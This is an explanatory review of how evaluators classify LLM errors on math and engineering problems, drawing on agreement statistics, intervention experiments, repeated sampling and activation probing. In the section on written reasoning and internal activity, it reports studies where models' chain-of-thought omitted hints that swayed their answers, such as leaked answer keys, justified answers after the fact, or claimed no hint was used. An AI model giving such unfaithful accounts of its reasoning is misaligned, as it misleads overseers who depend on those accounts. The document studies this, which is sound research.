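This test is too easy to show that the categories separate misreading from faulty reasoning. The random alternative is usually implausible, such as a unit conversion error in a problem with no units. Suppose a judge could always rule out 14 of the 16 other categories, but had to guess when the alternative was one of the two most similar to the assigned category. It would score 14/16 + (2/16 × 1/2), or 94%. A judge could therefore score 92% without being able to distinguish a misinterpreted specification from a logical error. A harder test would always offer the most plausible alternative and include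 human judges.

The ErrorMap paper also compares its results with an earlier manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and finds similar proportions. The manual analysis attributed 4% of the errors to misunderstanding the question. But two labellers can report the same proportions without agreeing on a single case. If each attributes 4 of the same 100 errors to misunderstanding, they could be choosing eight different errors.

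### When people disagree about the question

A labeller needs to know what a question means before calling a response a misreading, and a study of business questions shows how much this can matter. For *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 405 "what-if" questions, such as how many customers would leave if complaints fell by half. Models translated each question into a structured specification that included which data to use, what to change and what to optimise.

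When the researchers asked LLMs whether each specification contained an error, the LLMs flagged 64% of them, while the majority vote of three people flagged 44%. Kappa between the two was 0.218, almost the same as for the two labellers in the invented example. With those flagging rates, chance agreement is about 48%, so this kappa means the models and people agreed on roughly 60% of cases. The paper gives the models' accuracy as 64%, which doesn't quite fit its other figures, but either number is poor for a yes-or-no question.

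An LLM judge did much better in another part of the study, where models wrote interactive programs directly from the questions. This judge was given a six-part statement of what each question meant and decided whether the program matched each part. On 40 samples, it agreed with a person's scoring 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. The tasks differ in other ways, but it makes sense that misreadings are easier to find when the judge is given the correct reading. For a technical problem, a reference solution that restates the conditions and the unknown would serve the same purpose.

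The people who wrote those statements of meaning often disagreed too. Two of the researchers independently recorded the intended meaning of every question, and their versions differed in some respect for 179 of the 405. They settled most of these by discussion, and a third person decided 19. One question asked how the probability of leaving varies for customers with one product and customers with three. It could mean comparing two existing groups, or predicting what would happen if customers changed the number of products they had.

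Textbook problems in mathematics and engineering are usually much clearer than this, so the rate of disagreement doesn't apply to them. But an unclear programming specification or a terse research problem can cause the same difficulty. Two labellers who interpret the question differently may disagree about whether a response misread it, even if they interpret the response the same way.

A model can be right when it disagrees with people. Gathani and colleagues also asked both people and models to classify each question by the type of analysis it called for. They reviewed the 119 cases where the two disagreed and judged the models' answers better in 17.

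### Agreement and validity

A label is valid if it is true of the response. Disagreement between labellers limits how many of their labels can be valid. If every answer has one correct label and two labellers disagree on 14% of answers, at least one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates must add up to at least 14%. Agreement doesn't show that a label is valid, because both labellers could be wrong about any of the remaining 86%.

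LLM judges are especially likely to share mistakes, both with each other and with the models they judge. Gathani and colleagues found that different models often misread the same question in the same way. Asked how to make customers most likely to respond to a campaign, two of the three models optimised total spending instead. A judge that made the same mistake would find nothing wrong with the response, and a second judge might well agree. The three judges that each accepted at least 90% of incorrect engineering steps must have agreed on the wrong verdict for most of them.

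A simpler reason people can share mistakes is that they follow the same rule. Suppose one team tells its labellers to treat the misuse of any technical term as a misunderstood problem, and another team tells its labellers to treat it as a wrong analysis. Both teams then label the same 100 wrong answers, of which half are like the answer of 30 to the car problem and half are plain calculation slips. Each team could report a kappa of 1, even though the two teams would disagree about all 50 borderline cases. Training more labellers to follow either rule would not show that the rule was right.

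## Testing a label by changing the problem or asking again

When two teams follow different rules and disagree about what to call an error, an experiment might settle the disagreement, even though more labelling won't. Each label implies a prediction about which changes will help, and an experiment can test it.

| Label | State the problem more clearly | Supply the governing equation | Ask for a recalculation or offer a calculator |
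|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood problem | Should help | May not help | Should not help |
| Wrong analysis | Should not help | Should help | Should not help |
| Calculation slip | Should not help | Should not help | Should help |

These predictions are rough. In the bar problem, a model that had overlooked the bar's weight and was then given the full formula, PL³/3EI + WL³/8EI, would have to go back to the question to find a value for W, so the equation would correct a misreading. A clearer statement of the problem can also correct a wrong analysis, as it may have done for the nursery children with the birds and worms.

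Changing a number in the problem is sometimes more informative than offering help. One borderline response listed the bar's weight of 400 N but used PL³/3EI and answered 8 mm, so it either overlooked the weight or treated it as negligible without saying so. If an evaluator raises the weight to 4,000 N, the weight alone causes 20 mm of sag and the correct answer becomes 28 mm. A model that left out the weight because 400 N was too small to matter should now include it. If it still answers 8 mm, it probably overlooked the weight or left it out without checking its size.

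### Equations, tools and rewording in EngTrace

Gull and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind on EngTrace. Their engineers had labelled wrong answers from some of the same models, so we can compare the results with what we would expect from the labels. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and the changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Change | Model | Before | After | Difference |
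|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing equations supplied | gpt-oss-20b | 0.810 | 0.878 | +0.068 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.853 | 0.837 | −0.016 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.980 | 0.989 | +0.009 |
| Python offered | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.862 | 0.859 | −0.003 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.982 | 0.992 | +0.010 |
| Extended reasoning switched on | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.852 | 0.969 | +0.118 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 0.872 | 0.942 | +0.070 |
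| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.878 | 0.917 | +0.038 |

The equations appeared in the question as they would in a handbook, without tables of data. If the labels are right, gpt-oss-20b should benefit most, because the engineers attributed 26% of its wrong answers to the formula or principle, compared with 14% for GPT-5.4 mini and 11% for Claude Sonnet 5. Of the three, only gpt-oss-20b had a statistically significant gain.

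The gain was also about as large as it would have been if the equations had repaired every formula error and nothing else. Without the equations, gpt-oss-20b lost 0.19, roughly 0.026 of it on responses with no readable answer. If formula errors made up 26% of the rest, they would account for about 0.042. The full gain was 0.068, but part of that arose because the model left fewer answers empty, and on problems it answered both times the gain was 0.044. The close match is partly luck, since the 95% interval for the 0.068 runs from 0.031 to 0.106.

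For GPT-5.4 mini, the same calculation predicts a gain of 0.02. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of 0.044 or more, so finding no gain is weak evidence against the labels.

The result for Python looks worse for the engineers, but it wasn't a fair test of their calculation label, because GPT-5.4 mini could choose when to use Python and did so on only 18% of the problems. The engineers attributed 75% of the model's wrong answers to calculation, and correcting all of those would have added about 0.10 to its score. If it used Python equally often on problems it would have got right and wrong, the expected gain falls to about 0.02, too small for the experiment to detect. A fair test would make the model run every calculation in Python.

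Switching on extended reasoning, which lets a model work at length before it answers, had a much larger effect. GPT-5.4 mini gained 0.118, close to the roughly 0.11 it had lost to calculation errors. However, a model that reasons for longer can also reread the question and reconsider its formula. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini's responses contained more of the reference solution's intermediate results, and fewer of its correct answers contained arithmetic slips. The gain would be expected if the calculation label were right, but it could also be expected under the other labels.

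Gull and colleagues also had another language model paraphrase the problems while keeping every number, unit and symbol. None of the 11 models' scores changed significantly. This fits the small share of setup errors, but the paraphrases were meant to change the wording, not clarify it, so they give little evidence about whether a clearer question would help. A model's average score can also stay the same when some answers improve and others get worse.

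Writing a faithful paraphrase was difficult. Engineers rejected 39 of the 314 paraphrases that had passed automatic checks, mostly because a missing or altered qualifier changed the physics or the quantity sought. An evaluator who used one of the rejected paraphrases would have posed a different problem and might then have blamed the model for solving it.

### Removing the engineering

In *EngiBench*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on several versions of the same engineering problems. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old. Level 1 problems take one step and Level 2 problems take several. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

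| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9 | 66.6 |
| Rewritten, with new wording, new numbers or both | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| Knowledge supplied | 85.5 | 68.6 |
| Purely mathematical | 89.4 | 79.2 |

The rewritten version tests whether a model depends on familiar wording or numbers. It doesn't test reading alone, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. The language model that rewrote the problems was also told to make the answer as difficult as possible.

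The knowledge-supplied version comes closer to isolating one part of the analysis, recalling the relevant facts and formulas. Zhou and colleagues measure its benefit at Level 2 as 7.0 percentage points over the rewritten version, but it is only 2.0 points over the original. The knowledge-supplied version can also state assumptions, such as that no heat is lost, so it sometimes does more than help the model recall facts and formulas.

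The mathematical version removes the engineering context and leaves mainly the computation. Accuracy at Level 2 is 12.6 points higher on this version than on the original, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a description into mathematics. That seems right for these models, but that step includes both reading the description and analysing it.

In one of their examples, a platform 2 m wide sinks 0.01 m into water under a 60 kg load, and the problem is to find its length. The mathematical version is "Let x = 60 / (2 × 0.01 × 1000). Find the result." The solver only has to divide to get 3, and no longer needs to know that the platform displaces water weighing as much as its load, or that the unknown is a length. The conversion would therefore give the same help to a model that had misread the width and to one that had used the wrong principle.

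Another example asks how much hydrogen chloride forms when one mole of chlorine reacts with two moles of hydrogen. In the mathematical version, the model is told to take the smaller of the two amounts and double it. Choosing the smaller amount is the main step in the analysis, because the chlorine runs out first.

An intermediate version of the problem could separate misreading from wrong analysis. For the bar, it would list a 600 N force at the free end and a 400 N weight spread evenly, and name the sag at the free end as the unknown, but give no equation. If answers improved from the original to this version, that would suggest misreading, and any further improvement when the equation is added would suggest wrong analysis. The list must not hint at the method, which is harder to avoid with terms like "average speed" that are defined by a formula.

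Averages also hide large differences between models, so a diagnosis based on the average would fit neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Gemini 2.5 Flash well. At Level 2, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 37.3% on the rewritten problems to 53.9% with knowledge supplied and 69.4% in mathematical form. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only 2.4 and 2.5 points from the same two steps.

### Prompts that tell a model to check its work

Yoshida and colleagues kept the problems the same but changed the prompt, asking the model to check five things as it worked: whether it had extracted every condition, introduced unstated assumptions, verified the prerequisites of the theorems it used, satisfied all the conditions, and made clear why each step was valid.

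They compared it with three other prompts: the ordinary one, one that only asks the model to pay particular attention, and one with two broad questions about understanding the problem and reasoning logically. Each model attempted 4,300 MATH problems ten times. The table gives the average number of wrong answers.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | "Pay attention" | Two broad questions | Five specific questions |
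|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,110.9 | 1,104.8 | 1,102.0 | 1,078.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 691.7 | 596.2 | 473.8 | 442.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,058.1 | 2,067.7 | 2,067.0 | 2,021.6 |

The five questions removed 36% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, 3% of Llama's and 2% of Gemma's. Most of the improvement for Qwen3-32B did not depend on the specific questions, since the two broad ones had already removed 218 of the 249 errors that all five removed.

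The prompt's effect doesn't confirm that any of these errors were misreadings, because the prompt covers both conditions and theorems. A model given it might reread the question, choose a better theorem or redo the arithmetic. Yoshida and colleagues did not relabel the errors after changing the prompt, so we don't know which kinds became rarer. Some of the drop in errors may also come from formatting, because answers had to match the reference exactly and the new prompt may have led models to write equivalent answers in the expected form.

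On the egg problem, Llama answered 157 with the ordinary prompt and gave exactly the same response when asked to pay attention. With the five questions, it again reached 157, then added 156 to get 313 because 157 was less than 200. This correction applied the condition it had left out before. But the model made the correction at the end, when checking a candidate answer, so the prompt may have improved its checking more than its first reading of the problem.

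An evaluator could test the labels by splitting the prompt into two, one asking only about the problem's conditions and the other only about theorems. The first prompt should mostly repair answers labelled as misreadings, and the second should mostly repair those labelled as wrong analyses. If both prompts repaired both groups equally well, the labels would not help an evaluator choose between them.

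### Adding a sentence that doesn't matter

Evaluators can also make a problem harder to read without changing its solution. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with GSM-NoOp, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, each with an irrelevant statement added. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% among the models tested.

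The answer 185 would be correct if the question were "How many kiwis of at least average size does Oliver have?", so a model that gives it may have misunderstood the problem. But the model could also have understood that the question is about all the kiwis and made a wrong analysis, subtracting the smaller ones because word problems rarely mention a number that the solution doesn't use. The drop in accuracy shows that the extra statement caused errors, but not whether they were misunderstandings or wrong analyses.

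One objection to such tests is that the extra statement may change what a reasonable reader takes the question to mean. People normally mention details because they matter, so a reader might suppose that Oliver throws the small kiwis away. Another objection is that without results from people on the same problems, a fall in accuracy is poor evidence of a weakness peculiar to models. Adding a warning that some details may be irrelevant would help to separate a wrong guess about the writer's intention from a failure of reasoning.

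Later researchers have tried to control what the added material implies. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) gives instructions for writing such material, which researchers call distractors. A distractor must fit the topic and be text that could plausibly confuse a reader, but it must not suggest anything that would make a different answer correct.

Some recent models can ignore a lot of material they don't need. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on a four-step chain of logical rules with irrelevant rules added. Most models could handle 32 extra rules, and gpt-oss-20b still answered every problem correctly with 128, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64. These rules are probably easier to ignore than the small kiwis, since nothing about them suggests a subtraction. Still, gpt-oss-20b's result makes it unlikely that its errors in EngTrace, where it had the lowest score,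 come from a general inability to pick out what matters.

Irrelevant details in pictures seem to cause more trouble. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that models mention the distracting detail much more often in wrong answers than in correct ones, and that models trained to reason mention it more often than their base versions do. It also reports that models often treat the detail as evidence. A mention alone is weaker evidence that the detail caused the error, because a response can mention a detail to dismiss it, and a confusing picture might produce both more mentions and more errors.

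### Asking the same question twenty times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different responses. Suppose a model attempts the egg problem 20 times. If it ignores the lower limit and answers 157 in 18 attempts, something about the problem or the model reliably leads to that misreading. If it does so in only 2, the model can usually read the problem correctly. A labeller who saw only one of the wrong responses would give it the same label in both cases.

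Twenty attempts are enough to tell a frequent misreading from a rare one. The 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 68% to 99% if the misreading occurs 18 times, and about 1% to 32% if it occurs twice.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a related idea to divide a model's errors into bias and variance. Bias is the error in the model's average response, and variance is the spread of its responses around that average:

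$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer, and it rises as the errors become rarer or more varied.

One way to calculate this is to give each possible answer a 1 if the response chose it and a 0 otherwise, then measure squared distances. The squared distance between a wrong response and the correct one is 1² + 1² = 2. If a fraction p of the responses give the same wrong answer and the rest are correct, the average error is 2p. The squared bias is 2p² and the variance is 2p(1 − p), so variance makes up a fraction 1 − p of the error.

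| Twenty attempts at the egg problem | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 answer 157, 2 answer 313 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 2 answer 157, 18 answer 313 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| 18 give 18 different wrong answers, 2 answer 313 | 1.80 | 0.855 | 0.945 | 52.5% |

The top and bottom rows each show two correct answers, but the errors point to a single cause only in the top row. For their main results, Hägele and colleagues use a different measure of distance, based on the probabilities a model gives to each answer, but they report similar patterns with squared distances.

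Their study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety tests, mostly with at least 30 attempts per question. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error when the reasoning was longer, partly because harder questions take longer. But the same pattern appeared within single questions. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter halves, the longer half had a higher share of error from variance, although accuracy was similar.

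One wrong response to a long problem is therefore a poor guide for a labeller to how the model usually fails on it, because the next attempt may well go wrong somewhere else. A more capable model doesn't necessarily solve this. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent and sometimes less so.

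A wrong analysis can be as consistent as a misreading, so bias and variance don't distinguish the two. If 18 of 20 responses to the bar problem replace the weight with a force at the midpoint and answer 9.67 mm, the error is a wrong analysis, but it is as consistent as 18 answers of 157 would be. Hägele and colleagues describe bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. That description may suit an agent carrying out a task, but a model answering a science question can be consistently wrong because it keeps using the wrong formula.

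The division also applies only to the answers, not to the working behind them. Eighteen answers of 8 mm to the bar problem could come from ten responses that forgot the weight and eight that called it negligible, so a labeller has to read each response to count how often a particular misreading occurs.

### Repairs that work for another reason

The main objection to testing labels this way is that an answer can become correct after a change that did not address the cause of the error. This can happen by chance. Suppose a model misreads each of 100 problems in 10% of attempts. On a single run, it will get about 10 of them wrong. If an evaluator labels those 10 as misreadings, rewords the questions and runs them again, about 9 of the answers will be correct even if the rewording did nothing, because the model already gets each problem right 90% of the time.

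The simplest control is to resend the original question too. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this when comparing different presentations of the same logic problem, to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. In the example above, the unchanged questions would also produce about 9 correct answers, and the apparent benefit of rewording would disappear. Gull and colleagues avoided this issue by running their experiments on a fixed set of problems, whether or not the model had originally failed them.

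An added equation or instruction can also help just by making the model work more carefully. A suitable control is an addition of similar length that shouldn't address the supposed cause, such as correct equations from an unrelated chapter. Yoshida and colleagues' request to pay attention served as a control because it didn't name a kind of mistake. It removed 95 of Qwen3-32B's errors, so those 95 shouldn't count as evidence that the model had been ignoring conditions or misusing theorems.

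Trying each repair on errors with the other label can also help show whether the labels predict which errors it fixes. Suppose clearer wording repairs 60 of 100 answers labelled as misreadings, while repeating the original question repairs 20. This is good evidence for the label only if clearer wording repairs fewer of the answers labelled as wrong analyses, say 20 of 100 rather than 60. Whoever assigns the labels should do so before seeing which answers the repairs fixed.

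For a single problem, an evaluator can combine these controls with repeated sampling. Suppose a model answers 157 to the egg problem in 18 of 20 attempts. Repeating "at least 200 eggs" at the end of the question reduces this to 1 in 20, while adding instead that the number must be one more than a multiple of 156 only reduces it to 17. The model could evidently do the mathematics but was failing to use the limit. If "check your answer carefully" had worked just as well as repeating the limit, the model might have read the limit correctly but not applied it to 157.

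## What written reasoning and internal activity reveal

Evaluators rarely run such experiments on every wrong answer. They usually read the working and choose a label, which is enough if the label only describes the response. To say that a misreading caused the wrong answer, they need two premises:

1. The working misstates the problem.
2. The working shows what produced the answer.

A labeller can check the first premise against the question. The second is an assumption about the model, and it is false if the model reached its answer some other way and the working only justifies it. Researchers call working "faithful" when the second premise is true.

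### Working that leaves out the cause

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that looks just like a misunderstood term. Asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compares hemispheres and correctly answers no. It also answers no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

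A labeller who saw only the second response would probably conclude that the model misunderstood "south of", but the first response uses the term correctly. The model answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. Arcuschin and colleagues think that models often start with a bias towards one answer on questions of a given form, then produce an argument to justify it. In other cases the reversed wording may lead a model to recall different facts, but here both responses use the same facts.

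Such contradictions are uncommon. Among 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, the researchers counted 13.5% as unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

Experiments that plant a hint in the prompt find omissions much more often. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. These features shifted models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises both studies and extends the second to 12 models with downloadable weights.

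Young used 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad set of academic subjects and 198 from graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. If the answer changed to that option, Young counted it as influenced by the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's written reasoning openly relied on the hint. One hint moved the wrong option to first place and rarely changed an answer. The other five were written hints, and each appeared in 5,976 runs.

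| What the hint claimed | Answers changed to the hinted option | Working acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

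Overall, the judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Some of the unacknowledged changes may have had nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so an answer that would have changed anyway could count as influenced. This would matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, because that hint changed the fewest answers. The result also depends on how acknowledgement is judged. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other LLM judges, put acknowledgement of the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%.

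Many models write a long draft of their reasoning and then a shorter answer for the user. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the drafts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A labeller who reads only the answer therefore has much weaker evidence of what influenced it.

### Mistakes in the working that don't affect the answer

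The hint experiments show that a model's written working can omit a cause of its answer. They don't show that a misreading in the working can have no effect on the answer, a possibility that matters more for labels. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) comes closer to testing this. The researchers changed a number in a critical step of a model's working on a word problem, so that carrying the error forward would give a wrong answer. Models sometimes still reached the correct answer without writing anything that identified the error.

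Arcuschin and colleagues reproduce a response with a similar mismatch that nobody planted. The problem, from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, is to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. For n = 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes a = 3, b = 3 and c = 2, then calculates 2(3) + 3(2) = 12 = 4(3). The proposed values don't satisfy the equation, but the calculation uses b = 2 and c = 3, which do. A labeller could mark the proposed values as an error, but that error didn't affect the calculation.

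The same response then includes a test of one combination for n = 2, which fails, and states that a careful examination rules out every larger n. The final answer, n = 1, is correct, but the working doesn't justify it, so the answer may have been a guess. In a separate conversation, the same model classified the step as an obviously invalid deduction.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for these shortcuts only in correct answers, since a bad step in a wrong answer is more likely to be an ordinary mistake. This is a fair reason to trust the working more when the answer is wrong. The kind of answer also matters, because a model can easily justify either answer to a yes-or-no question after the fact. But if a response to the egg problem drops the lower limit, works through the multiples of 156 and arrives at 157, that is exactly the number the misreading would produce, and an unrelated cause would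 be unlikely to lead to the same one.

Labellers may also have less working to go on in future, if models come to solve more hard problems without writing their reasoning out.

### Asking a model what it got wrong

An evaluator can also ask the model to explain its mistake. Singha Roy, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs understand Math?*, built an error scheme this way. Four models, now old, solved problems from MATH: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama-3-8B and Mixtral-8x22B. When an answer was wrong, the researchers gave the model the correct solution and had it describe where its own solution had gone astray. They used software to group similar descriptions, which gave seven categories:

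- complete misunderstanding of the question
- partial misunderstanding of the question
- a method unrelated to the question
- a suitable method applied incorrectly
- calculation error
- incoherent output
- no solution

Another model, Mathstral-7B, then assigned these categories to the steps of each wrong solution. The MAPLE score weights the errors by how serious survey respondents considered them, and combines this with measures of the solution's validity and redundancy. Singha Roy and colleagues say the score decreases with validity and increases with redundancy, but their printed formula, tanh(error × validity / redundancy), does the opposite.

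Borderline errors can fit more than one category. The answer of 30 to the car problem, for example, could come from partly misunderstanding "average rate" or from applying a suitable idea incorrectly. The models' descriptions of their own errors are also weak evidence of what caused them. Each model was shown the correct solution, so it could produce a plausible diagnosis by comparing that solution with its own answer, as any LLM judge would. The procedure didn't check statements such as "I misunderstood the question" against what had produced the answer.

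A simple control would be to give another model the same question, wrong response and correct solution. If its diagnoses were just as good, the first model's self-descriptions would be no better evidence than an ordinary judge's labels. Self-descriptions might be worse in some cases, since *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models used hints in a question but wrote that they had seen none.

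### Separating setup from calculation inside a model

Some researchers examine a model's internal activity instead of its explanations. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of layers.

Probing tests what information a model's activations contain. A researcher trains a simple classifier to predict a fact, such as whether a problem calls for addition, from the activations alone. If the classifier succeeds on new problems, the activations contain information related to that fact.

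Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect the answer. The researcher runs the model on two problems, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer changes.

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) separated setting up a problem from calculating the answer, first in models' answers and then in their internal activity. The models solved word problems, such as finding what Weng earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. They also did each step alone, either writing the expression without calculating it or calculating a ready-made expression. The researchers compared answers given directly with answers given after written working. The gains below are averages for Llama-3 8B and three Qwen2.5 models, in percentage points.

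| Task | Correct response | Gain from written working |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 10 | 62.8 |
| Calculate 12 × (50/60) | 10 | 58.7 |
| Write the expression, using numbers | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 |
| Write the expression, using letters | x × (y/60) | 6.7 |

Without written working, the models made fewer errors in writing expressions than in calculating them. A wrong final answer given without working could therefore easily come from a calculation error after a correct setup. But the expression tasks don't separate misreading from wrong analysis. A model that writes 12 × 50 may have missed the word "hour", or it may have read the wage correctly and failed to convert the minutes to hours.

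For the internal tests, Cheng and colleagues used simpler problems of one or two steps, which the model answered without written working. In Llama-3 8B, they copied activations from a problem whose answer was 5 + 3 into one whose answer was 11 − 7. When they copied from layers 13 and 14, the model became more likely to answer 18, which is 11 + 7. The copied activations supplied the addition but not the numbers. When they copied from later layers, the model moved towards 8, the answer to the first problem. The results suggest that the model works out the operation first, adds the numbers to it around layers 15 and 16, and calculates from about layer 18.

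The operation didn't depend on the wording of one story. Activations from a problem with the answer x − y could turn 5 + 3 into 5 − 3 in an unrelated problem. This is good evidence that setup and calculation are partly separate in these models. It is weaker evidence about reading, because the problems differed in words like "buys" and "eats", and understanding those words was nearly the same as choosing the operation.

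### Errors in planning

A much smaller model allows a closer look at what happens before a mistake. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on invented school math problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. Most quantities depended on others, and many were irrelevant to the question. The researchers kept the arithmetic easy by using only remainders after division by 23.

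Researchers trained probes to predict, among other things, whether the answer required a given quantity. In one test, which used problems from their longest set with a newly chosen question for each, the model calculated 1,566 unnecessary quantities in solutions that reached the correct answer. The probe had wrongly classified 1,196 of these as necessary before the model wrote any of its solution. Across all quantities, the probe was right 92% of the time.

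Those detours did not harm the answers. For wrong solutions, Ye and colleagues looked at the first quantity the model tried to calculate when it shouldn't have. Another probe predicted whether a quantity was both necessary and ready to calculate. It was right 98.3% of the time overall on the longest problems, but for 354 of 671 of these first mistakes, it wrongly predicted that the quantity was both necessary and ready just before the model wrote the step. The probe showed what the model was about to do, but a researcher still needed the correct solution to recognise the step as an error.

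These errors resemble wrong analyses more than misreadings. Another probe recovered which quantities depended on which with about 99% accuracy, so the activations nearly always contained the relationships stated in the problem. But that figure is an average, and the model may still have misread a relationship in the problems it got wrong. The model was also tiny by current standards and was trained only on problems of this type.

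Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, tested a larger general-purpose model, Llama-3.3-70B, for errors like subtracting the small kiwis. They wrote new distracting clauses because the original ones weren't public. When the model wrote out its working, it solved 95.0% of the ordinary problems and 78.0% of those with a distracting clause. A harmless clause containing the same number reduced accuracy only to 89.8%.

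The model's activity can be divided into four stages. By layer 22 of 80, probes at the point where the model is about to give its answer can no longer recover names and other story details. The model has chosen the operations by layer 36, the numbers arrive at layer 40, and the final answer becomes readable towards the end. Qu and Gomes found the same order in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B, at different depths.

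To find where the distraction took effect, Qu and Gomes used 346 pairs of problems in which the model succeeded with the harmless clause and failed with the distracting one. They replaced the activations for the whole distracting problem with those for the harmless one. This fully restored the probability of the correct answer up to layer 22, but restored only about 10% by layer 36. They conclude that the distraction corrupts the planning of operations, which happens between those layers, and not the earlier processing of the story.

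The patching results alone don't rule out an early misreading. Replacing every activation for the problem at layer 20 also removes any misinterpretation that formed at layer 10, so the repair would work whether or not the model had misread the problem by then. The results show when the model has taken the information it needs from the problem's words, and the researchers saw much the same drop with pairs of problems that the model solved correctly.

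Their other experiments are stronger evidence for a planning stage. They identified 297 attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, in layers 23 to 36. Switching these off reduced accuracy on previously solved problems to 2%, while switching off 297 heads elsewhere left it at 98%. Doubling the output of 134 of the heads, which tended to counteract the distraction, corrected 51% of the distracted answers. Doubling the output of randomly chosen heads corrected 19%, so even an unrelated change can appear to fix some answers.

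Two people labelled 60 failures from each condition without knowing which heads were off. They counted a planning failure if the response reflected a correct reading of the problem but used wrong operations or left out necessary ones. With the 297 planning heads off, 91% of failures were planning failures. With the other heads off, 10% were, and the rest were misreadings and arithmetic slips.

This is the closest thing so far to an internal counterpart of wrong analysis, but it still relies on labels taken from the model's written working, which can be debatable, as the researchers' own example shows. In that problem, fog is spreading over a city 42 miles across and takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles, so it takes 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. With the planning heads turned off, the model answered 398, asserting that the whole city takes as long as 3 miles. Qu and Gomes consider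 its comprehension intact. But 398 is the correct answer to "How long does it take to cover 3 miles?", much as "2" was correct for John's marbles, so a labeller could reasonably call this a misunderstood problem.

### What a successful probe doesn't prove

Information can be readable from a model's activations even if the model never worked it out. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examines problems such as one in which Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13. If a probe recovered 60, that wouldn't show that the model had added first and then subtracted, because activations that contain the answer, 47, and a copy of the 13 also determine 60 (47 + 13). In the study's first two experiments, the sum wasn't readable before the model began its answer.

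A probe can even detect an error that the model isn't making. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, used multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were labelled with the student misconceptions behind them. Probes on the activations of six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters chose the right misconception out of 23 in 41% to 47% of cases, compared with 9.6% for always choosing the most common one. They did almost as well from the question alone. The models may represent which mistakes a question tends to cause, or the probes may have picked up features of the question that go with certain misconceptions. Neither explanation would mean that the models shared the misconceptions.

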